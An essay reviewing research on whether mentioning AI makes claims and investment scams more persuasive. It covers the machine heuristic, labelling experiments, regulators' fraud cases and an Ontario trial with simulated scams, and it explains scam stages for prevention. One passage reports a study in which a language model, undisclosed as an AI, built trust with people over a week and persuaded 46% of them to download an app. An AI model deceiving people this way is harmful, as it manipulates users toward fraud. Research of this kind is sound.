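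The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. People can think an article less accurate and still support the policy it describes, as they did in Britain, because support also depends on their politics. Wittenberg and colleagues found that a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a misleading post but hardly changed whether people said they would engage with it. This difference between belief and engagement helps reconcile the two papers on AI recommendations, since a label could increase the sharing of fake stories without increasing belief in them. It can't explain the Weibo result, which is about belief, or why both belief and willingness to share fell in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment.

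The topic probably matters too. In the pooled experiments on news, Wang and Huang found no overall effect of machine authorship on how people evaluated the news itself, but a negative effect for social and political subjects compared with environmental ones. This comparison is between studies that differ in many other ways. The rise in belief in false Weibo posts was also much larger for food safety than for disease prevention, but there were only two false posts on each topic, so the wording of a single post could explain the difference.

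The researchers in China suggest that their result reflects a national difference, because official messages there present AI as a symbol of progress and the public is more optimistic about it. They did not test this, and they recommend experiments that compare countries directly. Differences from the Western experiments in the label, subject and style of the posts could also explain the result. Favourable reactions to AI labels have appeared outside China too. Altay and Gilardi cite an earlier Dutch experiment in which journalists preferred news labelled as written by a person, while other participants tended to prefer the same news labelled as written by a computer.

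The last explanation, and the most relevant to fraud, is the role that the label gives the AI. "Written by AI" describes how someone produced a text, and may suggest carelessness. "Recommended by AI" and "checked by AI" imply that something has already assessed the content, so readers have a reason not to assess it themselves. This would account for the lower ratings in the first case and the extra sharing in the second. However, none of these experiments randomly assigned the same story to "written by AI" and "recommended by AI" labels, so the explanation remains untested. The two papers on recommended news also disagree, so the AI's role can't be the whole explanation.

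A swindler who claims that "an independent AI has checked our returns" is using the AI as a judge. Two experiments come close to testing the effect of that claim. Danry's participants believed false headlines more after an AI had confirmed them, but no participants saw the same verdict from a person. Horne compared an AI with other judges, but only as sources of warnings. A direct test would have an AI, an auditor or nobody vouch for the same false investment return, and would measure how much people invested.

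## Why does the mention of AI persuade, and whom?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why naming an AI might make a claim more convincing. People may assume that machines are accurate and impartial, treat an AI as an expert, or be impressed by a technical explanation they can't check. They may also trust AI because it has earned some trust. These explanations imply different victims, so knowing which are right could help prevent fraud. A good explanation also has to show why naming AI had no effect or put people off in many experiments.

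### The belief that machines are accurate and impartial

The researchers in China explained their results with the machine heuristic, which Sundar (2008) proposed in *The MAIN Model* as part of a theory of how people decide what to believe online. People can't examine everything they read, so they rely on cues that bring a rule of thumb to mind. For example, a long message may suggest a strong argument.

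Under this theory, a cue persuades only if the person notices it, the rule comes to mind easily, and the rule is relevant to the decision. The word "AI" should therefore help sell a trading bot most when it is prominent, when the customer already thinks of machines as accurate, and when accuracy is what the customer is worried about. Sundar adds that people are often unaware of using such a rule and will say only that a message felt credible. If so, victims of a scam may be unable to say whether the mention of AI persuaded them.

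Sundar bases the machine heuristic partly on an earlier experiment with Nass, in which people read identical news stories but were told different things about who had chosen them. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had, but they liked the stories most when they thought other users had chosen them.

Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested the idea more directly with 160 people who booked a flight through a chat agent, which was either a machine or a human. When the agent asked for their credit card details, people were more willing to give them to the machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, this difference appeared only among participants who agreed with statements about machines being trustworthy.

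The theory predicts this result, because the cue should work only on people who already believe the rule. General comfort with online shopping probably doesn't explain it, since believers and non-believers were equally willing to give their details to a human. But the participants only reported what they intended to do, and keeping a card number safe takes different skills from picking investments. Sundar warned that criminals could exploit the rule for phishing, because the people running a machine have motives even if the machine may not.

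Some people believe machines are more precise than humans, while others believe machines can't make nuanced judgments. Molina and Sundar (2022) call these beliefs the positive and negative machine heuristics in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a seven-question scale to measure how strongly a person holds the machine heuristic. They link it to descriptions of machines such as "expert" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous".

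This could explain why the same AI label helps in one experiment and hurts in another. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because both a rise and a fall in trust can count as evidence for it. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring what each person believes about machines, as Sundar and Kim did, and using those beliefs to predict who will respond.

### Borrowed authority

Sundar lists a separate authority heuristic, under which people believe a source because they take it for an expert or an official body. A seller could exploit this by presenting an AI as an expert. The two heuristics imply different results when researchers compare an AI with a human expert. The AI should be more persuasive than the expert if people respond to a machine's impartiality, and about as persuasive if they respond to expertise.

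The results described earlier mostly fit the second prediction. An AI did about as well as a human expert in the experiments on policy messages and recommended news, and worse than a doctor in medicine, so it seems to match a human expert's authority at best.

### Explanations that people can't check

"Our returns are high because our AI finds profitable trades" mostly repeats the claim that returns are high, though it sounds like an explanation. Research on how people respond to such empty explanations has focused on brain science.

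In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble seeing things from someone else's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. Some versions of each explanation added that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which didn't help explain the finding.

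Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Irrelevant brain science made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not to 48 experts. Adding it to good explanations made the experts less satisfied with them.

A later meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, found that the effect was mild among lay people. It was weaker when people gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing an argument was than when they rated their own satisfaction, which is a reason to doubt that it would change decisions about money much.

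Väth and colleagues ran their own test with 430 people. Participants at every level of expertise preferred the good explanations, though by surprisingly little, and irrelevant brain science raised ratings mostly among the less expert. The team also tried one of the examples on 887 biology and biochemistry students in lectures over more than a decade. On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated the good explanation 0.83 on average without the brain science and 0.28 with it. Irrelevant technical detail can therefore backfire, at least with an audience that has some scientific training.

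Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that padding an explanation with a plain reference to the brain worked as well as padding it with neuroscience jargon. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for the idea that brain images are unusually persuasive. If AI works the same way, the word itself may persuade buyers as much as a paragraph about neural networks. That would fit the placebo experiment by Kosch and colleagues, in which an elaborate story about a neural network raised expectations no more than a simple rule did. But none of the neuroscience experiments tested explanations that mention AI.

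### Machines that pretend to read minds

A false demonstration seems much more persuasive than a false explanation. *Empirical neuroenchantment* (2014) describes showing 58 students a "brain scanner" that supposedly decoded thoughts. The researchers had built it from 1960s medical scraps and the dome of an old hair dryer, and they used a magic trick to make it appear to read each student's mind.

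Twenty-six of the students should have spotted the deception easily. Their professor had repeatedly taught them that mind-reading by brain scan was impossible and had tested them on it in the final exam. He had also told them he worked as a magician and demonstrated mind-reading tricks in class. Most of the students, including those who had taken his course, still found the machine plausible.

Olson, Cyr and colleagues tested 59 people with a more convincing machine, which had a sham scanner and sham electrodes, and told them that AI decoded the signals. The machine appeared to infer people's preferences and detect their errors, then gave them random feedback about their attitudes to charity. About 80% came up with reasons why the feedback was true of them, and their attitudes moved towards it. Nobody voiced any suspicion of the mind-reading, according to *People Thought an AI Was Brilliantly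 Analyzing Their Personalities* (2023).

The feedback shifted people's attitudes but, again, didn't change their behaviour, in this case how much they donated. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the same trick without the technology, so we can't tell from the results how much AI or neuroscience contributed. People may have believed the machine just because they had seen it work.

### Trust that AI has earned

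Some trust in AI is justified. AI systems now write working software and hold conversations that would have seemed out of reach a decade ago. Someone who has watched an AI do something difficult has good evidence that AI can do difficult things.

This evidence doesn't carry over to a claim that an AI will beat the market. Developers can check whether AI-written software runs, and correct code stays correct, but a correct market forecast loses its value as people act on it. If an AI predicts that copper will cost more tomorrow and buys heavily, its buying pushes the price up today and reduces its profit. Other traders have capable AI too, which makes the competition harder. Before costs, investors as a group earn whatever the market earns, so one can do better than average only if another does worse.

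A guaranteed return is even less plausible. Suppose an AI predicts the direction of 55% of its trades correctly, each trade wins or loses the same amount, and the trades are independent. That would be a valuable skill, but the AI would still lose more trades than it won in about a quarter of all runs of 20. Anyone who owned a system that couldn't lose could borrow money to trade with, and would have little reason to ask strangers for deposits.

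Also, even if a customer is right about what AI can do, it doesn't follow that this particular seller has it.

### Invented predictions about people's investing

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) compared AI, astrology and a personality test as sources of predictions about people. The 238 participants gave the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test modelled on the Myers-Briggs, and played an investment game. Over ten rounds, they divided a virtual $10,000 among high-, medium- and low-risk investments, believing that good results would raise their pay.

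Each participant then read three supposedly personal predictions about their future investing, one from each source, in random order. The researchers had written the predictions in advance. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who could expect above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and could expect below-average returns.

The predictions from all three sources were essentially the same except for their openings. The astrological version began with the Moon approaching Saturn, and the personality version with the participant's Myers-Briggs profile. The AI version began, "Within the digital echo of your actions, AI sifts through the noise". Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 for validity, reliability, usefulness and how personal it seemed.

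People found the AI's invented predictions fairly convincing. The estimated validity rating of a flattering AI prediction was 5.10 for a typical participant (a woman with a bachelor's degree). Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.93). The personality test scored 0.07 points higher than AI, which could easily be due to chance (−0.18 to 0.32). Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower than flattering ones, whatever the source.

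People cared more about whether a prediction was flattering than about where it came from. Lee's (2024) thesis on the same participants, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, reports that flattering predictions also seemed more personal, reliable and useful. People were also more willing to believe the prediction than to trust its source. They rated reliability, which covered trust in the source, 0.91 points below validity. A flattering forecast may therefore persuade even someone who doubts the AI behind it.

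The Barnum effect could explain much of this. It is people's tendency to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, and it helps make horoscopes and personality tests seem true. Most people can remember staying calm about money, so a prediction that they handle their emotions well will seem to fit. Filling in a questionnaire beforehand gives them a reason to think somebody worked the answer out for them.

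The comparison with the personality test weakens the claim that the word "AI" has a persuasive power of its own. If it did, the AI's predictions should have been more persuasive than the test's. The confidence interval rules out an advantage for AI of more than about 0.18 points. A swindler who tells people that a personality profile shows they are natural investors might do just as well as one who credits an AI.

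Being believed more than astrology is a low standard, although astrology does influence some investors. Lee cites a survey in which about a third of American millennials said they had based a financial decision on a horoscope. The experiment included no unlabelled prediction and none from a human financial adviser, so it can't show whether naming AI raised belief at all. Participants also saw all three sources side by side, which may have made the difference between AI and astrology larger than if each person had seen only one.

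### Who believed the predictions

Lee and colleagues also measured which participants were more inclined to believe the predictions. The table shows roughly how much a prediction's validity rating changed with each characteristic. Each figure is the researchers' estimate multiplied by one standard deviation, a typical difference between people, so that the characteristics can be compared.

| Characteristic (one standard deviation higher) | Change in validity rating | Statistically significant? |
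|---|---|---|
| Paranormal belief | +0.4 | Yes |
| Favourable attitude to AI | +0.35 | Yes |
| Interest in one's future investing | +0.3 | Yes |
| Analytic thinking | +0.2 | No |
| Self-rated gullibility | −0.15 | No |
| Conscientiousness | −0.2 | Yes |
| Age | −0.25 | Yes |

The researchers had expected analytic thinkers to favour the AI's predictions over astrology, but found no significant sign of this. Analytic thinkers weren't more sceptical of the predictions either, and if anything rated them slightly more valid. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to mislead, possibly because they could work out the answers to the questions, whereas people can't work out whether they will turn out to be above-average investors. Most investment pitches are closer to that kind of prediction than to Jones's questions.

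The result for paranormal belief is less surprising given that the questionnaire asked about God, heaven and the soul as well as psychics and black cats, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone is superstitious. Two of the fifteen statements were about astrology and horoscopes, which probably helps to explain why the link with paranormal belief was stronger for the astrological predictions than for the AI's.

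Lee and colleagues also found that people who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI's, and they call belief in AI a kind of "rational superstition". But their experiment would probably have produced this correlation even if the two beliefs were unrelated. All three predictions told each participant essentially the same thing, so anyone who thought it was true of them had a reason to rate all three highly. The flattering version also raised all three ratings, and the listed controls for this analysis don't include which version people read.

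Another problem is that participants answered the questions about themselves after reading the predictions. Being told by an AI that they were gifted investors may have made some of them feel more warmly towards AI, and the researchers suspect that people who had just believed a prediction were reluctant to call themselves gullible.

### Does knowing less about AI make people keener on it?

Across seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were usually more receptive to it. Most people expect the opposite. In four polls, 64–74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. When asked which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurer chose those who knew more.

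The researchers measured AI literacy with tests of 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions rather than self-ratings. In one study, 234 undergraduates said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, and those with lower scores were more willing to use it. In another, 401 people said how often they had used AI tools over the past six months, and lower scorers reported more use. This held after the researchers accounted for general knowledge, gender and readiness to adopt new technology.

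The researchers attribute this pattern to a sense that AI is magical. In a survey of 1,006 Americans, people who scored lower on a 25-question test agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and had a stronger preference for an AI over a person to do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe. Each extra correct answer was associated with a preference for AI 0.10 points weaker on a seven-point scale. The sense of magic accounts for only 0.01 to 0.03 points of that difference, or perhaps 10–30%.

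The awe did not come from confidence in AI's abilities. In a survey of 1,000 people, lower scorers thought AI was less capable and feared its effects on humanity more, but were still slightly more interested in AI products. Trust is therefore probably not the only reason people are receptive to AI.

The result reverses for tasks that seem to suit a machine. In the last study, 1,006 people considered ten tasks. Some considered tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while others considered tasks from the same fields that relied on abilities people and machines share, such as checking facts. Each extra correct answer on the 17-question test was associated with 0.12 points less preference for AI on the human-seeming tasks and 0.08 points more on the others.

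None of the ten tasks involved finance, but predicting prices sounds much closer to checking facts than to writing an opinion piece. People who know more about AI may therefore be more receptive to a trading bot, while the awe of people who know less may matter more for an AI companion or spiritual adviser. A warning about trading bots that reaches only people who know little about AI could then miss many of the people at risk. Knowing about finance may matter more than knowing about AI when someone has to judge a promised return.

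Careless answers could have produced some of this pattern. People who click at random do badly on a knowledge test, and their ratings tend to average near the middle of the scale. They would therefore seem more open to AI than attentive people where attentive people prefer a human, and less open where attentive people prefer AI. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, which should have removed some of these people but probably not all. Their comparison of 27 countries avoids the problem because it measured knowledge from data on jobs, courses and programming activity. Countries with less AI expertise were more positive about AI products, even after the researchers adjusted for income, schooling and life expectancy. But countries differ in many other ways, and a pattern across countries may not hold for individuals.

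Lee and colleagues found that people who felt more familiar with AI, astrology or personality psychology were no more or less likely to believe the predictions. This doesn't contradict Tully's findings, because feeling familiar with AI is different from scoring well on a test about it. The predictions were also about the participants themselves, whereas Tully's studies measured willingness to use AI, which doesn't require believing what it says.

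Tully and colleagues suggest that demystifying AI could make it less appealing, but they measured people's knowledge and did not try to change it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that a sense of magic may also lead customers to overestimate a product. In the British news experiment by Wang and colleagues, a short explanation of generative AI made readers less suspicious of an article labelled as AI-written. Teaching people about AI may therefore reduce both their awe and their distrust of it. Which change matters more for a fraudulent pitch probably depends on whether the target was in awe or suspicious to begin with.

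## How do scams use the promise of AI?

Real investment scams combine the mention of AI with fake advisers, forged certificates and invented profits. Nobody runs the same scam without mentioning AI for comparison, so we can't tell from court cases how much of the money the mention of AI brought in. Court cases do show when swindlers mention AI and what else is influencing the customer at the time.

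The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed the largest of these cases on October 29, 2026, against BG Wealth Sharing, a supposed hedge fund, and DSJ Exchange, the platform on which its customers supposedly traded cryptocurrency. *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (Romero, 2026) summarises the complaint. A month earlier, the SEC sued two other platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, over combined losses of more than $15 million, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026). The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) describes in detail an older case against a platform called Morocoin and six other companies. These are allegations, and no court had ruled on the merits of the BG Wealth or Cryptoaiml cases when Romero reported them.

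### The advert and the chat group

The Morocoin scheme began with social media adverts, some of which used deepfake videos of prominent financiers. The adverts led to "investment clubs" on WhatsApp, each with a "professor" who commented on the economy and an "assistant" who chatted with members from day to day. Two of the clubs were called AI Wealth and AI Investment Education Foundation.

*Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that Cryptoaiml's operators impersonated the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, in a group called "Citadel AI Community", and copied his biography from the firm's website. The group's assistant claimed to be a Harvard graduate from Miami.

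BG Wealth relied more on its own customers, who earned bonuses for recruiting others through a 12-level system. One promoter in California had about 5,000 people below him and opened an office. BG Wealth also had a professor, its purported founder Stephen Beard, though the SEC believes that name is an assumed identity.

At this stage the AI gives people a reason to join, but most of the trust comes from humans. The scammers evidently thought an AI wasn't enough, since they used a professor or a famous executive to promote it. The experiments suggest they were right, since people who have to act on advice tend to prefer it from a human.

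Some other members of the group posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the signals, and the SEC alleges that at least some of these people were part of the scheme. A newcomer would see what looked like a crowd of satisfied customers, which would be persuasive whatever the group was selling.

### The AI story

BG Wealth claimed that its AI produced trading signals with 99.6% accuracy. It sent customers a signal with a code, which they pasted into DSJ Exchange's website or app. This supposedly allowed BG Wealth to pool their money into a large short-term bet on the price of Bitcoin (Washington State Department of Financial Institutions, 2026). The department ordered both companies to stop. Cryptoaiml offered similar signals with a "98% accuracy rate", while TSAI Pro rented out AI bots that would do the trading.

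A promise of a 60% monthly return raises the question of where the money comes from, and most answers give the customer something to check. In 1920 Charles Ponzi, whose name now stands for paying earlier investors with later investors' money, promised 50% in 45 days and said he earned it by trading postal reply coupons. Sceptics could check that far too few coupons existed to support a business the size of his.

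The claim "our AI predicts the price" gives customers nothing they could count to check it. The seller can refuse to show how the AI works without seeming evasive, because honest trading firms also keep their models secret. The seller can also cite AI to explain why nobody offered such returns ten years ago, and why thousands of small customers can get them at once, since software is cheap to copy. Customers who notice that the returns are abnormal therefore have a reason to think an unusual technology is producing them.

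Invoking AI probably works better on people who already want to believe than on sceptics. Irrelevant neuroscience made explanations only mildly more satisfying to lay people, and mentioning AI may do no more than stop an interested customer from asking more questions.

The accuracy figure leaves out the size of the wins and losses, though it sounds like evidence. A system that makes 1,000 trades, earning $1 on each of 996 and losing $250 on each of the other four, is 99.6% accurate but loses $4 overall. The figure is also hard for a customer to contradict. At one signal a day, a 99.6% success rate means one loss about every 250 days, and the scheme in the SEC's complaint lasted roughly eight months, so a customer who had never seen a losing trade would have had no reason to find that odd.

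### What the promised returns amount to

Money that grows 60% a month multiplies by 1.6¹², or about 281, in a year, so $1,000 becomes about $281,000. At 10% a year, the same growth would take 59 years.

BG Wealth made inconsistent promises. Besides "at least 60%" a month, it said that customers could double their money within 40 days. According to the Washington State Department of Financial Institutions' *Investment Scam Tracker* (2026), BG Wealth also said that 2,000 USDT (a crypto token meant to be worth a dollar) would earn 1,500 USDT a month for life, which is 75% a month. The largest promised return in the table comes from another SEC case, involving Privvy Investments. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026) reports that its owner allegedly guaranteed profits of more than 100% in as little as 21 days from AI trading bots.

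| Promise | What $1,000 would become in a year, with profits reinvested |
|---|---|
| 60% a month (BG Wealth) | $281,000 |
| Doubling every 40 days (BG Wealth) | $558,000 |
| 75% a month (BG Wealth) | $825,000 |
| Doubling every 21 days (Privvy) | $171 million |

The absurdity is easy to miss because nobody advertises the yearly figure. Sixty percent a month is only about 1.6% a day, which a customer might consider a decent day on the stock market. Someone who adds up twelve months of 60% instead of compounding them would expect a $1,000 deposit to grow to $8,200 in a year, when the compounded total is about 34 times that.

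BG Wealth and DSJ Exchange allegedly collected more than $130 million. If they had earned the promised 60% a month on that sum, they would have had about $37 billion after a year and more than $10 trillion after two. Those profits would have had to come from people who lost bets on Bitcoin, so even a cleverer AI could not have made more than those people had to lose.

### Forged credentials

A customer may accept that an AI could beat the market and still wonder whether this company has one. Claims about AI can't resolve that doubt, so scammers use paperwork to persuade the customer.

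BG Wealth and DSJ Exchange both filed real forms with the SEC. BG Wealth filed a Form ADV, claiming to be a type of adviser that doesn't have to register. DSJ filed a Form D, a notice that a company is selling securities under an exemption. Filing either form doesn't mean the SEC has approved the company. But BG Wealth and DSJ allegedly made certificates bearing the SEC's seal, then sent investors to the SEC's public databases to confirm the filings. Investors who checked would have found a genuine entry on a government website, which would have made them more confident.

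The details behind the filings were suspect. BG Wealth's main office was a rented mailbox, its US phone number was disconnected, and its auditor is not listed in any public register of accounting firms. Cryptoaiml filed a Form D and registered with the US Treasury's financial crimes unit within 14 days of incorporating. The executive named on the Form D does not appear to exist, and the SEC alleges that the notarisation of his signature was forged.

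In April 2026 the SEC (2026) obtained a final judgment against AI Investment Education Foundation, one of the Morocoin clubs, over misrepresentations in its Form ADV. In June it obtained another, in a related case, against a company with a similar name, AI Financial Education Foundation. Both were default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant doesn't answer the case.

AI contributes almost nothing at this step. The same certificates would serve a fake gold mine equally well.

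### The dashboard and the first withdrawal

Once customers deposit money, their balance appears to grow. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2026) found that the DSJ Exchange app is customised for each user and that the earnings it shows appear to be fabricated. The Alberta Securities Commission's *ASC issues cease-and-desist letters to prevent further harm to victims* (2026) reports no evidence that any legitimate trading took place on DSJ's sites or apps.

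Morocoin's platform was more realistic, showing real-time prices for various crypto assets and crediting customers with losses as well as profits. The SEC alleges that no trading took place there either. Occasional losses probably make a fake record more believable, and customers could check that the displayed prices matched those on a genuine exchange.

A dashboard balance that rises almost every day would look suspicious if a human were doing the trading, but it seems natural when the trader is said to be an AI. The dashboard also gives the AI the track record it lacked. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students were also most persuadable when they could see a perfect record.

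Some customers test the system by withdrawing a little money. The Washington regulator cites online reports that a limited number of BG Wealth's investors withdrew small amounts, and calls this a common way of building trust in crypto scams. Sensible people recommend the test to their friends, and a successful withdrawal is much better evidence than a number on a screen, but it only proves that the operator has some cash. The SEC alleges that BG Wealth and DSJ paid back no more than $25 million, using money from newer investors. A customer who receives $100 can't tell whether an AI earned it or another customer deposited it.

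### Larger deposits

After the first profits, scammers ask for more money. Cryptoaiml allegedly pushed investors to sell the securities in their brokerage and retirement accounts, and some cashed in their employee stock options after hearing that crypto trading on the platform was "more profitable and less risky". It told VIP members that Citadel Securities would bear up to 90% of their trading risk. Investors would have little need for this protection if the platform's signals were right 98% of the time, as claimed, but the offer removes the remaining reason to keep deposits small.

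Morocoin's clubs moved their members on to "security token offerings", which they compared to buying shares in a company before it lists on the stock market. They told members the offerings were the best way to earn more or win back losses. One token supposedly came from NeuralNet, a company combining AI, robotics and brain implants, but neither the company nor the token existed. The AI Wealth professor promised "a 0 risk advantage and 100% explosive profits!" One investor put in $50,000 and believed he had made about $300,000.

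The SEC alleges that these offerings and the later fees caused most of the losses in the Morocoin scheme, so the AI signals seem to have served mainly to build trust. If that is typical, the AI's contribution is difficult to measure even in principle, because customers who came for the signals may have lost their savings on a token.

BG Wealth rewarded recruiting with the same AI signals that supposedly produced its customers' profits. According to the Bahamian regulator, customers received two extra signal codes for each new promoter they enrolled. This should have made people suspicious, because if the software could make everyone rich, there would be no reason to ration its signals by how many friends someone brought in.

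The sums taken per customer differed widely. Cryptoaiml took about $12.5 million from more than 300 people, or roughly $40,000 each. BG Wealth and DSJ took an average of about $580 from each of more than 223,000 crypto addresses, though one person can use several addresses. Both schemes advertised near-perfect AI signals. I suspect the gap comes from something other than the AI claims, particularly weeks of attention from a supposed executive in one case and mass recruitment in the other, but the schemes differed in too many ways to be sure.

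### Paying to get the money out

These scams eventually stop customers from withdrawing their money. BG Wealth's customers first faced fees of up to 20% and delays of several days, and then DSJ blocked withdrawals altogether. In April 2026 the FBI seized one of BG Wealth's websites, and the purported founder blamed a "Chinese hacker". Late that month BG Wealth announced a regulatory audit and required customers to pay 12% of their account value for it before they could withdraw. The Texas State Securities Board (2026) describes the same charge as an "exit tax" or "compliance fee". Cryptoaiml allegedly told customers that their accounts were frozen and they had to pay to unlock them.

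The false profits make this last step much more lucrative. Suppose a customer deposits $1,000 and the dashboard shows growth of 60% a month for six months. The displayed balance is then about $16,800, and a 12% "tax" on it is about $2,000, twice the original deposit. Paying looks sensible because it would release eight times as much. The Washington regulator heard from one investor who had paid $2,000 and got $1,000 out.

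Customers have to pay the fee with money from outside the account, which reveals the fraud. If the balance were real, the company could deduct the fee from it.

AI matters to these demands only because customers who never believed in it would not believe in the balance it supposedly earned. Otherwise, the demands rely on people's fear of losing money they think they already own. Even then, some customers kept paying. According to the Texas regulator, BG Wealth blamed DSJ Exchange for the trouble and told people to pay a new platform $100 to move their accounts there. The Alberta and Washington regulators warn that other swindlers will now approach the victims and offer to recover their money for a fee.

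### Shops, gadgets and shares

Trading bots are the most common version in these cases, but scams also use the promise of AI to sell other things. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Ascend Ecom, alleging that it charged people tens of thousands of dollars to open online shops and falsely claimed that its AI tools would help them earn thousands of dollars a month. As in the trading scams, the promise of AI serves to explain why the owner will be paid for doing almost nothing. But a shop is easier to inspect than a trading bot, because the owner can see whether anybody buys anything.

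Other companies sell a real product by claiming an ability it lacks. In 2025 the Commission brought a case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. The trading platform Cryptoaiml also claimed 98%, but anyone can quickly test a detector on texts of known origin, while customers of a trading platform can only test it with their own money and the platform's own figures.

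Scammers also use the promise of AI to promote shares. In a joint alert, FINRA and other regulators warn of schemes in which promoters spread false claims about a small company's AI, wait for the share price to rise, and sell their own shares before it falls.

### When the scam hides its AI

The Morocoin clubs hid one AI, in their deepfake adverts, and boasted of another, in their signals.

A recent experiment found that hidden AI can be effective in "pig butchering", a fraud in which criminals spend days or weeks befriending somebody before they mention an investment. Gross reports in *AI Outperforms Humans at Building Trust for Online Scams* that researchers from four universities had participants chat for a week with either a language model or a human operator, without knowing when they were talking to an AI. At some point the model or operator recommended an app, and 46% of those who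 talked to the AI agreed to download it, against 18% of those who talked to the human. The model was an older version of Anthropic's Claude, so current models may well do better, although Anthropic says that newer versions go through additional testing meant to reduce deceptive behaviour.

The request was harmless and the researchers never asked for money, so the result measures a step towards fraud rather than fraud itself. The conversation, not the word "AI", persuaded people, as when GPT-5 outdid human advisers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Telling the participants that their new friend was a machine might have removed the advantage, but that would need a separate test.

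AI appeals to criminals mostly because it could cut their costs. These frauds now use thousands of people, some of them victims of trafficking, to keep up the conversations. The researchers think that AI could do much of this work and call in a human only when somebody seems ready to pay. The "assistant" in a WhatsApp group could then be a chatbot that pretends to be a Harvard graduate and recommends a trading bot that doesn't exist.

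## Does the promise of AI bring in more money?

An experiment that runs the same pitch with and without a mention of AI could show how much the mention adds to a swindler's takings, which court cases can't. The OSC's 2024 trial, the source of the 22% figure mentioned earlier, came fairly close, but it changed several things at once, and only part of the difference can be due to a promise about AI.

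### The Ontario scam trial

The OSC and the Behavioural Insights Team gave 2,010 Canadian adults $10,000 each in pretend money and showed them a simulated social media feed with six investment offers. Three copied lawful offers: an exchange-traded fund (a basket of investments that trades like a single share), a registered robo-adviser (an automated investment service) and a cryptocurrency. The other three were scams on the same themes. Participants had to invest the whole sum as if it were their own. Part of their pay depended on how their investments performed over a simulated year, so they could earn a little more by choosing well but couldn't lose their own savings.

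The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups and showed them all the same lawful offers. One group also saw conventional scams, modelled on real posts and full of the usual warning signs, such as guaranteed returns, pressure to hurry and bad grammar. Another saw "AI-enhanced" versions that the researchers made with free or cheap AI tools.

The last two groups saw the enhanced scams with some protection. One group first read an inoculation, a post from a trusted source, such as a regulator, that gave an example of a scam and listed common warning signs. The other had a simulated browser plug-in that marked suspicious offers in yellow or red and estimated how likely each was to be a scam.

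| What participants saw | People | Average put into scams | Lawful offers minus scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional scams | 480 | $4,361 | $1,279 |
| AI-enhanced scams | 530 | $5,328 | −$656 |
| AI-enhanced scams after inoculation | 511 | $4,771 | $459 |
| AI-enhanced scams with browser warnings | 489 | $3,682 | $2,637 |

People put $967 (22%) more into the enhanced scams than into the conventional ones. (One line of the OSC's report misprints the increase as 2%.) The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the variation in people's choices implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly $640 to $1,290.

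The last column of the table measures discernment in dollars. Someone who split the money evenly would put $5,000 into scams and score zero. Participants scored somewhat above zero with conventional scams and slightly below zero with enhanced ones, so the enhancement eliminated what little ability they had to tell scams from legitimate offers.

After a year in the simulation, the average portfolio was worth $6,485 in the group that saw conventional scams and $5,373 in the group that saw enhanced ones. All four groups' results fit a rule in which every scam became worthless and the lawful offers grew by 15%.

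The 22% is hard to apply outside the trial because participants had to invest everything. Most people who see a scam on social media scroll past it, and a scammer's main task is to get money out of somebody's bank account. The trial measured how much money AI enhancement moves from lawful offers to fraudulent ones among people who have already decided to invest. A scammer who uses AI would not necessarily find 22% more victims or take 22% more from each.

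The OSC suspects that the real effect is larger, because AI tools keep improving and the researchers thought it inappropriate to test deepfakes. That may be true of AI-made scams, but people might also check more carefully before risking their own savings, which would shrink the effect.

### How much of the 22% comes from the promise of AI

Only one of the three enhanced posts invoked AI, by advertising an AI trading algorithm. For the fund, the researchers used generative AI to correct the grammar and formatting and make the text more persuasive, but nothing in the OSC's description suggests that the post mentioned AI. For the cryptocurrency, they made a video in which a "respected industry expert" gave a testimonial. The testimonial adds a human authority, and it works best if viewers don't notice the AI.

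Even that post doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning AI. Its conventional counterpart offered a robo-adviser or trading bot, so both groups saw a pitch for software that would invest for them. The conventional version also had grammar and formatting errors, which the OSC doesn't list for the enhanced one. A difference between the two could come from the word "AI", from better writing or from the different promises in the text.

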